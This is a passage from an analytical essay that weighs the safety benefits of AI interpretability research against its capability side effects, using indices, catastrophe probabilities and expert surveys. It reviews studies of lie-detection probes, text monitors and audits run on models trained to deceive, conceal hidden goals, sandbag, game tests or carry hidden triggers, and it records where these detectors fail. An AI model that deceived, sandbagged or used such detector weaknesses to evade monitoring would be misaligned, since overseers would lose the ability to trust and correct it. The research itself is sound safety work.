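A gain of seven days on one model doesn't bring the frontier forward by seven days. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model that researchers often study, has an index of about 115. Raising that by 0.28 leaves the model 47 points behind Claude Fable 5. The frontier moves only if the developers of the strongest models adopt the method, it works at their scale, and they don't already have something equivalent. The effect on the frontier is often zero, but it could also be larger than seven days if the method helps big models more or other researchers build on it.

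A general index can also miss the capability that matters most. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own domain. A method that made models much better only at breaking into computers might hardly change their scores on the general index, though Epoch has a separate index for cyber capabilities. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* scores each model on four abilities instead of one, on the grounds that benchmark scores contain more than one dimension. That probably describes models better, but it brings back the problem of weighing one ability against another.

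Even a perfect capability index wouldn't show how harm increases with capability. Epoch's scale is linear by design, but when it launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon. The evaluation organisation METR defines this horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, a gain of 0.28 points lengthens the horizon by about 4 percent, which is about 2.4 minutes for a model with a one-hour horizon and 24 minutes for one with a ten-hour horizon. Someone who thinks danger grows in proportion to the horizon should count the second gain as ten times worse, even though both gains are the same size on the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* uses four measures rather than relying on one, including the index and the logarithm of the time horizon.

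#### No index for safety

Safety has no accepted counterpart to the ECI. The same formula could produce a score for each model from safety benchmarks, but it assumes that the benchmarks mostly measure one thing. Desai and colleagues found that several kinds of safety benchmark correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, so the resulting "safety index" might largely measure capability, possibly with the scale reversed. Researchers would also have to agree on which benchmarks to include. A model that refuses every dangerous request but flatters every user could score as fairly safe or fairly unsafe, depending on how many benchmarks test each behavior.

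Without an index, there is no annual rate of safety progress, so a safety gain can't be converted into days. One could instead ask how long other safety researchers would have taken to find the same result. If they would have taken three months, the project saved three months of safety research and advanced capabilities by seven days. But these figures can't be compared directly, because saving three months of work on a problem that doesn't matter is worth less than having an extra week to prepare for one that does.

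Some people weigh safety against capability directly, without converting them to common units. In the discussion of *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 forum post, one participant quoted a writer called 1a3orn. The writer would prefer a world in which, five years from now, everyone who trains a model has good tools for looking inside it, to one in which nobody has the tools but capabilities arrive six months later. At 14 index points a year, six months of progress is 7 points, or the combined effect of 25 projects that each add 0.28 points and all reach the frontier. 1a3orn accepts that much acceleration in exchange for a whole field's worth of working tools, and it would be far too much for a single probe.

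#### Shares of each field

Another participant in the same discussion argued for publishing on the grounds that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so an equal contribution to both would be a much larger share of interpretability's progress. Comparing shares is appealing because 5 percent more safety and 1 percent more capability are both percentages and so need no common unit.

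The exchange rate is still there, though. Dividing both sides of the condition for raising the field's ratio, *C* × Δ*S* > *S* × Δ*C*, by *S* × *C* gives

Δ*S* / *S* > Δ*C* / *C*.

So comparing shares is the same as asking whether a project raises the field's ratio of safety to capability. If the field has 20 units of safety and 80 of capability, a project that adds one unit to each increases safety by 5 percent and capability by 1.25 percent, and passes easily. It does so only because the field has neglected safety, and judging projects by the field's ratio has the same weakness.

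### Probability of catastrophe

People worried about existential risk care about a project's safety benefit and capability side effect because both change the probability of a catastrophe. If the safety benefit lowers that probability by 0.05 percentage points and the capability side effect raises it by 0.02, the project lowers it by 0.03. Because both effects are in the same unit, no exchange rate is needed, and the only difficulty is estimating them.

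Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend thinking about reliability in "nines". If the probability of avoiding failure is *p*, the number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*).

A 90 percent chance of success is one nine, 99 percent is two and 99.99 percent is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. Halving the probability of failure adds about 0.3 nines, whether it falls from 10 percent to 5 or from 2 percent to 1.

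Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that extra nines remain valuable however many one already has. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 every year, civilisation lasts 1,000 years on average, and another nine extends that to 10,000. This is right for a risk that recurs indefinitely. For a danger that people face only once, such as a single risky transition to powerful AI, each extra nine adds much less than the one before. Going from one nine to two raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, a gain of 9 percentage points, and the next nine adds only 0.9. Two people could therefore agree on how many nines a project adds but disagree about its value because one expects the danger to pass.

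#### From capability speed to extinction risk

A commenter on the 2023 post gave an explicit exchange rate between capabilities progress and extinction risk. The commenter thought that publication norms might change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10 percent, and that this could change the chance of human extinction by 0.1 to 1 percent, depending on how likely one already thinks extinction is. If these figures are percentage points, the exchange rate varies by a factor of ten even before anyone assesses a particular project.

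Different prior beliefs could produce that range. Suppose a 10 percent speed-up increases the risk by one fiftieth of its starting value. For someone who starts at 5 percent, the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points, and for someone who starts at 50 percent, it rises by 1 point. Real opinions differ at least that much. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention estimates in the single digits for the coming century, while the scenario Gan used starts at 75 percent.

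The commenter didn't specify how long the speed-up would last, which matters as much as the prior. A 10 percent speed-up lasting one year brings the frontier forward by about 36 days, and one lasting ten years brings it forward by a year. The table shows what each reading implies for a project worth seven days, if its gain reaches the frontier and risk changes in proportion to the time lost.

| Duration of the 10 percent speed-up | Added risk, starting from 5 percent | Added risk, starting from 50 percent |
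| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 0.02 points | 0.2 points |
| Ten years | 0.002 points | 0.02 points |

The harm from the same 0.28 index points varies by a factor of 100. A safety benefit of 0.05 points would outweigh it in three of the four cells. The 0.28 points may not even cause net harm, because in Gan's model slowing capabilities can do more harm than good if safety research is unproductive.

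Yet the prior can matter less than the table suggests. In the row for one year, the side effect is always 0.4 percent of the starting risk. If the project's safety benefit is also proportional, say 1 percent of the starting risk, the benefit is 0.05 points for the first person and 0.5 for the second. The project then lowers risk by 0.03 points for the first and 0.3 for the second, so both should support it despite their different priors.

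The prior doesn't cancel if it reflects a belief about the project. Someone may start at 50 percent because they think alignment is so hard that today's methods will contribute almost nothing, so for them the side effect is large and the benefit small. Someone else may start at 50 percent because they think developers will neglect safety methods that already work, and might expect a cheap, convincing tool to help a great deal. Asking both people for their probability of catastrophe would not reveal this difference.

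### Expert judgement

If nobody can measure these effects, a funder could ask people who know the field to estimate them. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* collects a few such judgements about interpretability. The post also gives its own ranking of some types of work by their potential to advance capabilities, with foundational insights highest, detection methods such as probing lower, and finding one more circuit very low.

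The contributing researchers disagreed widely. One thought that almost all interpretability work should be public and that its side effects were a low-priority concern. Stephen Casper observed that making a network more interpretable often makes it less capable. Neel Nanda expected benefits for alignment and capabilities to be "pretty correlated", but thought interpretability far better on balance than most capabilities work. He considered a better understanding of superposition well worth its side effects. A contributor named Lucius expected the level of understanding that alignment requires to carry a high risk of massive capability improvements. Nate Soares wished for a large research community that shared its results only among its members.

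These opinions are informative, but they contain no numbers, and the post concedes that they are hard to combine. A formal survey might ask experts to rate research areas from 1 to 5 for safety benefit and for capability side effects. Dividing one rating by the other would be a mistake, because the result depends on how much each step on the scale represents. Suppose the experts give area X a benefit of 2 and a side effect of 1, and area Y a benefit of 5 and a side effect of 3. X has the better ratio, 2 against 1.67. But if the experts think of each step as a doubling, the same ratings stand for 2 and 1 in area X and for 16 and 4 in area Y, so Y has the better ratio, 4 against 2.

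A better survey would pose a trade, as 1a3orn's comparison does, and ask experts how many days of faster capability progress they would accept in return for a given result. The answers would be in a unit that people understand, and the spread between them would show how uncertain the exchange rate is. The survey would also ask separately about the size of each effect, so that disagreements about facts aren't mistaken for disagreements about values.

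Ratings of whole areas can also mislead, because a few findings probably have most of the impact. Suppose 99 projects in an area each bring the frontier forward by one day and the hundredth brings it forward by 300. The average is about four days, but no project had that effect. An expert who has seen only ordinary projects will call the area harmless, and as the 2023 post points out, five minor publications that went well are little evidence of whether a major one will.

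### Conclusions that hold at any exchange rate

Some comparisons don't need an exchange rate. If a project raises safety and leaves capability unchanged, the net form gives it a positive value whatever *h* is, even if someone welcomes capability and sets *h* below zero. If one project gains more safety and less capability than another, it is better for anyone who considers extra capability harmful. If methods P and Q had been tested on the same benchmarks, P would have been better in this way, because it gained 10 points of safety to Q's 6 and 1 point of capability to Q's 2. These conclusions hold under any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order, so they apply to points, standard deviations and nines.

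A range of exchange rates is enough to settle some of the remaining cases. Suppose everyone puts *h*/*v* somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. They will all approve a project whose ratio is above 0.5 and reject one whose ratio is below 0.1. They would therefore all approve the monitoring tool from the earlier comparison, which has a ratio of 10. They could still disagree about the training method, which has a ratio of 0.3, and discussing the exchange rate would help them more than refining the measurements further.

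In practice, a team can't show that a method's capability gain is exactly zero, only that it is probably below some limit. If the safety gain is at least 1 unit and the capability gain is at most 0.2, the project is worthwhile at any *h*/*v* up to 1 / 0.2 = 5. If a noisier test can only rule out capability gains above 2, the team can only be confident that the same project is worthwhile up to an *h*/*v* of 0.5. A team can therefore strengthen its case a great deal by testing capability more carefully, without changing its method. Safety gains need the same care, because a method that reduces sycophancy but weakens resistance to jailbreaks has no clear safety gain until someone weighs the two effects.

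How often these easy cases arise in interpretability is in dispute. The 2023 post considers it likely that interpretability's potential to advance capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment, and Lucius's view is similar. Suppose that's right, so that every unit of safety brings *c* units of capability. A project's net value is then

(*v* − *h* × *c*) × Δ*S*,

and the bracket is the same for every project. Either all of them are worth doing, and the largest is the best, or none of them are. Every project would have the same safety-capabilities ratio, so the ratio couldn't help anyone choose between them, and the exchange rate would decide the fate of the whole field. If *c* varies from one kind of interpretability to another, as the post's own ranking of probes below foundational insights implies, then there is something to gain from scoring the kinds separately.

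## Scoring methods that read a model

Methods that only read a model should be the easiest to score. They do not change its weights, so the direct capability change is zero, though someone could later use the results to improve its performance.

The safety gain is harder to measure, because people can often learn the same thing without looking inside the model. If a probe catches 90 percent of a model's lies and a monitor that only reads the model's text catches 88 percent, the probe's safety gain is 2 percentage points. The same subtraction applies to side effects, so an improvement that a developer could have got from the text monitor doesn't count as a side effect of the probe.

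### An early verdict

Hendrycks co-wrote a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. The fifth post, which predates every experiment described below, lists research areas in which he and his co-author think people can avoid capabilities externalities.

They write that transparency, their term for understanding the inner workings of models, "is not having any impact on capabilities research", because its supposed insights had not helped anyone improve a model. They also give it their lowest mark for tractability, since the field had failed at goals it set itself, such as finding a function that another person had deliberately planted in a model. Transparency therefore passes the externality rule because it had not worked, and that reason would no longer hold if it began to work.

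Their definition of transparency excludes the work most likely to have capability externalities. They concede that "understanding models better" in a broad sense, for example by studying how capabilities grow with scale, may have externalities, but they don't count such work as transparency. Most of the entry lists criticisms of transparency research, not all of which they endorse. One is that machine learning advances by improving on metrics, and transparency had none. Another is that people who each understand one part of a model may not together understand the whole. A third is that anyone worried about deception or hidden triggers could look for those directly.

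They give a stronger reason for accepting research on hidden triggers, which they call Trojans. Methods for planting triggers are too specialised to be much use elsewhere, and methods for finding them are relevant to safety, both of which would still be true if the research succeeded.

They describe how success in honesty research could backfire. Lie detection could uncover a model's hidden knowledge, which might let someone induce more advanced functions. They suggest that techniques might avoid this by focusing on the model's concept of truth instead of querying what it knows.

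### Probes and lie detectors

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. It takes the list of activations *a* at one layer, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*w* · *a* + *b*))).

Researchers fit *w* and *b* to examples of honest and dishonest replies, then choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm.

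Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, using pairs of prompts that told a model either to be honest or to deceive. They reported that the probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probes caught 73.2 percent of deceptive replies.

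#### Compared with a monitor that reads text

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained larger probes, some of which combine several layers and many words, on about 163,000 labelled transcripts. They tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

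On SHADE-Arena, a set of such tests, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 percent. The best text monitor, a language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, reached 97.7 percent. Random guessing scores 50 percent, so the probe's safety gain is 48.7 points over guessing and 1 point over the monitor.

That one point probably understates the benefit. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1 percent of harmless steps, one probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the agent turned to its secret task than did a monitor built on Kimi K3, another large open model. The probes also cost far less to run, which matters because a monitor is only useful if a company can afford it. But the comparison left out some of the strongest alternatives. The text monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, and monitors from commercial providers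 did badly because the providers blocked many of the requests.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents under pressure, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 97.9 percent. It caught 56.8 percent of the positive cases when researchers allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when they allowed 1 percent. Even at the 1 percent rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 innocent turns would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent, if the errors were independent.

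That probe read the activations of a separate model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed a record of what the agent, Google's Gemini, had done. The setup was in effect a text monitor with a probe attached, so a team could use it on an agent whose internals they cannot access.

#### Models trained to lie

Many tests use a model that has been told to lie. Cooney and colleagues also fine-tuned 13 models to act on a hidden belief or habit and deny it, for example by choosing feminine word forms for a user while claiming not to know her gender. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, where guessing gets 50 percent. The median for a linear probe of the 2025 type fell from 85 percent on instructed lies to 52 percent on the fine-tuned models. A new probe, trained on the model's answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 81 to 65 percent.

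A baseline language model that read the lying models' written reasoning, without access to their activations, scored 82 percent, which was better than the probes did on these models. The comparison is partly unfair to the probes, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. A probe could still be useful if models' written reasoning stops being informative.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of these models and one of their own, with a median AUROC of 90.8 percent. They also tried a baseline that ignores activations and instead asks the model whether it answered truthfully, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible replies. Its median was 91.3 percent. So far, then, the probes improve on their baselines for sabotage but not for hidden goals.

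Detectors can also fail on data that differs from their training data. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* that this mismatch could push false alarms to impractical levels.

#### How a lie detector could add capability

In the earlier example of a coding model, a probe followed by a second attempt cut rigged programs from 20 to 8 per 100 and raised correct ones from 60 to 69. If the developer could have used a text monitor that caught 14 rigged programs instead of the probe's 16, with the same 4 mistakes, retrying the 18 flagged programs would have given 67.8 correct programs and 9.6 rigged ones.

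| | Fewer rigged programs | More correct programs | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe compared with no monitor | 12 | 9 | 1.33 |
| Probe compared with text monitor | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.33 |

The benefit and the side effect both shrink to about 13 percent of their former size, but the ratio between them stays the same. A funder who saw only the ratio wouldn't learn that most of both was available without a probe.

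The warning about hidden knowledge is harder to put in numbers. A lie detector could be used to extract answers that a model believes but doesn't give, even though it produces only a suspicion score and so seems to fit the advice to focus on a model's concept of truth. If a model believes one answer to a four-option question and gives another, someone could insert each option in turn as the model's answer and keep the one with the lowest score.

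One experiment in *Telling FIBS* comes close to this. The researchers used a hint to push models away from the answers they gave without it, then tested whether a probe could detect if an answer matched the model's own belief. On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the best probes were nearly perfect. But a developer who wanted the model's own answer could have removed the hint, so the probe would add almost nothing to capability.

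Extraction would matter more if a model's ability stayed hidden under most ordinary prompts. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained underperforms on mathematics in English but works normally in other languages. A developer who discovered this could get better mathematics at once by translating the questions, which is a capability gain. She would also learn that her earlier tests had underestimated the model, which is a safety gain if the hidden skill is dangerous.

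Current probes may not make such discoveries often. In *Telling FIBS*, the AUROC for this model was 63 percent, but it rose to 93 percent when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that without the example the model doesn't believe it is underperforming, so the probe would have no lie to detect.

#### Whether lie detection tracks capability

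Cooney and colleagues ran much the same test on lie detectors that Ren and colleagues ran on safety benchmarks. They applied four detectors to 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and compared each detector's balanced accuracy on instructed lies with the models' scores on a general capability index. The rank correlations ranged from 41 to 71 percent. All four are above 40 percent, the level below which Ren and colleagues consider a correlation low, but with 31 models the 95 percent confidence interval for the lowest is roughly 7 to 67 percent.

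Two of the four detectors use no activations. One is the language model that reads written reasoning, and the other uses the tested model's output probabilities on unrelated questions. The correlation therefore isn't specific to interpretability. Lies by stronger models may be easier to detect, at least when the models are told to lie.

The correlation makes safetywashing possible, since a company could report better lie detection for each new model without having improved its detector. But Ren and colleagues' advice to leave problems that shrink with scale to capabilities researchers doesn't fit lie detection well, because a stronger model doesn't come with a detector. Cooney and colleagues had to train each of their probes again for every model, and somebody has to do that work no matter how good the results are.

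### Audits and hidden triggers

An audit is a better test of what reading a model's internals adds, since auditors can choose between looking inside the model and talking to it. In a 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found an objective that researchers had trained a model to pursue and conceal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a benchmark of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. In some runs, the investigator also had one extra tool.

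With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool needed no access to activations. It used a second language model to write the openings of many documents, and the audited model continued them as raw text. That raised success to 58.0 percent. Tools that read or altered activations helped on some models and hurt on others:

- On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent.
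- On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

The choice of baseline can change whether an interpretability tool appears to help. Some models, for example, expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one group, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting. A sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features related to AI governance, raised that to 8, and two tools that need no access to model internals raised it to 15. The autoencoder's benefit is therefore seven runs when compared with chatting, but minus seven when compared with the best alternative.

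Sometimes the investigator missed what was wrong with a model even though a tool had found a relevant clue. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same tool, so the result doesn't settle how useful reading activations can be.

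An audit leads to capability gains through the repairs that follow it. A developer who learns that a model hard-codes test answers or invents citations will fix the problem, which makes the model more useful to programmers and scholars. Removing a secret political loyalty doesn't have this effect. If chatting with the model or using a text tool would have exposed the same flaw, the interpretability method isn't responsible for the repair.

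Developers also audit real models before release, as Anthropic did when it analysed Claude's activations. Such an audit can find problems, but it can't give a success rate because nobody knows how many problems the model has. Planted behaviours are therefore more informative for scoring, though they may be easier to find than behaviours that arise on their own.

#### When the trigger is missing

A hidden trigger makes a model misbehave only in particular circumstances. An auditor who talks to the model can find the misbehaviour only by happening to create those circumstances. A method that reads the model's internals could in principle find the dormant behaviour while the model is acting normally.

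Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer users who ask about computer hardware towards a fictional company, and to deny doing so, when its instructions mark the user as an enterprise customer. It behaves normally for other users. Their probe caught 94 percent of the false denials when this trigger was present, at a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Without the trigger, it flagged only 2 percent of the denials, no more than its false-alarm rate, so it worked only for someone who had already found the trigger. The researchers suggest that the model in its normal persona may, in a sense, believe that it has no hidden goal.

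*AuditBench* includes a similar case, a model that gives only positive feedback to people who seem to be Anthropic researchers. None of the tools that use activations helped the investigator find this behaviour. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation did help, because the imaginary users tended to mention that they worked at Anthropic. This method exposed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. Neither experiment used a detector built specifically for triggers, so the results are evidence about general-purpose tools.

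### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Transparency research once lacked metrics but now has them. The most developed ones measure how well a method explains a model, not whether the explanation makes anyone safer.

#### What SAEBench measures

A sparse autoencoder has to rebuild a model's activations *x* from its features *h*. In its basic form, training minimises

(error in rebuilding *x*)² + λ × (sum of the features in *h*).

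A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which usually makes them easier to interpret but the rebuilt activations less accurate.

Researchers used to judge autoencoders mainly by this trade-off. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 200 of them on eight metrics and found that doing well on the trade-off didn't reliably mean doing well on the other metrics. The metrics test, among other things, whether a single feature matches a concept, whether a language model can predict from a written description when a feature will be active, and whether someone can change one fact in a model without disturbing others, such as making it place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The metric closest to a safety goal tests whether changing activations can remove dangerous biological knowledge while leaving other knowledge intact.

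Karvonen and colleagues don't merge the eight scores into one, because any weighting would be arbitrary. A researcher would have to choose a metric to measure the safety gain in a ratio, and that choice could change which autoencoder ranked highest. They also report that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of the tasks. They believe interpretability is more likely to reduce harm than to cause it, but acknowledge that insights from it could speed up AI progress in general.

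#### What MIB measures

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with two tracks. In the first, competing methods look for circuits, and the benchmark scores how much of a model's behaviour a circuit reproduces when the rest of the network runs on activations from a different input. Let *m* be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the alternative. Then

faithfulness = (*m* of the circuit − *m* of the empty circuit) / (*m* of the full model − *m* of the empty circuit).

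If the full model scores 5, the empty circuit scores 1, and a circuit with 5 percent of the connections scores 4, the last circuit's faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4. The benchmark repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, so researchers can't make a method look better by picking a favorable size.

Mueller and colleagues turn the results into two scores. One measures how far the circuits are from behaving exactly like the model, and the other is higher when the circuits perform well. A capability gain might come from the second score. A circuit that leaves out components that hurt the model's performance can have a faithfulness above 1, so a method that does well on the second score may also be good at finding parts of the network a developer would want to remove. The effect might be confined to one narrow task, and removing anything would mean changing the model.

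Methods in the second track try to locate where a model represents a particular concept, and they are tested on whether altering the concept there changes the model's behaviour as expected. A supervised method did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task (2025)* describes a later competition based on MIB, in which entrants improved on the early results in both tracks.

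None of MIB's tasks is about safety. The models complete sentences about who gave what to whom, add and subtract, name the colour of an object, and answer school science questions. Finding a better circuit for two-digit addition is progress in interpretability, but MIB provides no safety score to compare with a capability score.

#### Could they support a capabilities correlation?

Neither benchmark covers enough models. The autoencoders in SAEBench come from three language models, and the main comparisons use one. With three models, Spearman's correlation can only be 100, 50, −50 or −100 percent, so even a perfect result would be very weak evidence. MIB has five models, including one the researchers built around a known circuit.

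Adding models would bring a further difficulty, since scores on MIB and SAEBench might rise with capability simply because stronger models contain more to find. GPT-2 Small, the weakest model in MIB, gets none of the addition problems right and 3 percent of the science questions, and there is little point in looking for the mechanism behind an ability that a model doesn't have. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar in SAEBench, where the best type of autoencoder lost its advantage on one metric in the smallest model, probably because that model had only weakly learned the concepts involved.

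### Verdicts

All of these methods pass the externality rule if it applies to the model alone. If it applies to what people could do with the readings, as Hendrycks and Mazeika advise, we can't tell whether they pass, because none of these studies compared a model's general capabilities with and without a developer using the detector to retry or select answers. For the same reason, the safety-capabilities ratio has a denominator of zero, so the table gives the extra safety benefit instead.

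| Method | Externality rule | Ratio: extra safety benefit over a baseline | Correlation test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probes and lie detectors | Pass for the model alone; retries and hidden knowledge are possible routes to a gain, size unmeasured | Positive for sabotage by agents; about zero for hidden goals | 41 to 71 percent for instructed lies; data missing for trained lies |
| Trigger detectors | Pass, with the least plausible route to a gain | Data missing for specialised detectors; general tools that use activations lost to a text-based one | Data missing |
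| Sparse autoencoders | Pass for reading alone | Zero or negative in most comparisons | Data missing: three models at most |
| Circuit analysis | Pass for reading alone; finding harmful components could help developers | Data missing: no safety task | Data missing: too few models, and weak ones can't do the tasks |
| Audits using internals | Pass for the audit; repairs may raise capability | From about +7 to −4 points compared with chat; negative compared with the best text-based tools | Data missing: main results come from one base model |

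## Scoring methods that change a model

Probes and audits read a model without changing its weights, which is why their ratio had a denominator of zero. Steering, editing and training change what a model does. Researchers can run the same safety and capability tests on a model with and without the change to measure both parts of the ratio. But their choice of tests can determine whether capability appears to have gone up or down.

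### Computing a steering vector

A steering vector, like the one for the sycophantic medical chatbot, is the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of texts:

*v* = (average with the trait) − (average without it).

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), then *v* = (2, −1). While the model generates text, the researcher replaces each activation *a* with *a* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, an activation of (1, 1) becomes (2, 0.5). A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

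Persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, apply this method to character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the process can start from just a plain-language description of the trait, and the same vector can also be used for monitoring.

### Inference-time intervention, test by test

An older method shows how far the tests can disagree about a single piece of work. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, answer more truthfully. They worked in four steps:

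1. They trained a probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3 percent of the time.
2. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of those heads, they found the direction that leads from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones.
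4. While the model wrote, they shifted each head's output in that direction by 15 standard deviations.

The added vectors never change, so a developer can also store them in the bias terms of the model's layers. This makes the steering a permanent edit, and the scores below apply equally to it.

| Test of LLaMA-7B | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA, written answers (true and informative) | 30.5% | 43.5% |
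| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 25.7% | 25.9% |
| MMLU | 35.71% | 40.16% |
| Natural Questions (real search queries) | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Loss when predicting web text (lower is better) | 2.16 | 2.48 |

The TruthfulQA rows come from a version of the method that learned its directions from only 5 percent of the questions, about 40. With more questions, the method did better on Alpaca, a LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions, doubling the score for written answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

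The method fails the strict rule on the MMLU row, where the model gained 4.45 points. Guessing gets 25 percent on MMLU, so the model's margin over guessing grew by about two-fifths. The method easily passes on the last row, because the steered model gave the actual next word about 27 percent less probability on average. Li and colleagues suspect that MMLU improved so much because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's. That would make the gain less general than it looks, though Natural Questions, which has a different format, improved by a similar amount.

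**The ratio.** The safety gain is 13 points. Dividing by the MMLU gain gives 2.9, and dividing by the TriviaQA gain gives 8.7. If we count the worse loss as a fall in capability, the ratio is negative. (These figures are rough in any case, since the team varied how much of TruthfulQA it used from one experiment to another.)

The **trend-adjusted gain** is positive unless one extra point on MMLU normally brings more than 2.9 points on TruthfulQA. A slope that steep couldn't last, because a rise from 35 to 70 on MMLU would add more than 100 points to a TruthfulQA score that can't exceed 100. So the method almost certainly improved truthfulness more than an equal rise in MMLU from ordinary progress would have.

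A developer with the same 40 questions could instead have put them in the prompt as examples. That raised the score to 49.5 percent, higher than steering alone, and adding steering to the prompt raised it another 1.9 points, to 51.4 percent.

The **correlation test** flags the benchmark that steering targets. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has a capabilities correlation of 81.2 percent, so Ren and colleagues consider it highly prone to safetywashing. Steering hardly changed LLaMA-7B's score on that version, though it raised the score for written answers by 13 points.

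The correlation test and the before-and-after test disagree because Ren and colleagues compared many different models, while Li and colleagues compared a single model before and after adding a few dozen directions to it. Even if a safety score tends to rise with capability across models, a change to one model can raise its safety score without making it more capable. For judging Li and colleagues' change, the capability scores before and after are therefore better evidence than the correlation.

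The method doesn't quite avoid capability externalities, since three of the four general measures improved. But those scores do show that the safety gain was more than a by-product of the capability gain.

A truthfulness score can also rise because a model gives more unhelpful answers. Steering raised the truth score of Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, from 55.6 to 88.6 percent, but the score for true and informative answers rose less, from 51.5 to 74.0 percent. Dividing the second score by the first gives the informative share, which fell from about 93 to 84 percent. At high steering strengths, the model more often replied that it had no comment.

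### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting beat steering in a much larger test. It compared about a dozen ways of making two of Google's Gemma models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent.

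The overall score is the harmonic mean of those ratings, which punishes a low rating heavily. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 gets

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5,

and an answer with a zero for anything gets zero.

| Method | Average score (out of 2) |
| --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning through a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a steering vector learned by training) | 0.543 |
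| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

A later paper, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), disputes the last row. It found that autoencoder features perform nearly as well as LoRA if researchers use labelled examples to choose and name the features. They still perform much worse than prompting.

AxBench measures control over a model's output, such as whether it mentions a bridge, which is only loosely related to safety. It also measures capability poorly. Its closest measure is a rating for following instructions, which fell for every steering method as the researchers increased the strength. Strong steering therefore has a negative capability externality, so it satisfies the strict rule, but companies have little reason to use it.

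Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference between averages scored 0.24 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend. But if control by prompting does improve with capability, Ren and colleagues would advise leaving it to the rest of the field and working on methods that remain useful when prompts fail, for instance when a user has found a way around them.

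*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) applies the same comparison to a real incident, the extreme sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it with better training and a better system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to look inside the model. Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, is optimistic about interpretability in the long run but wrote that he could not yet point to a safety success story.

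### Side effects on safety

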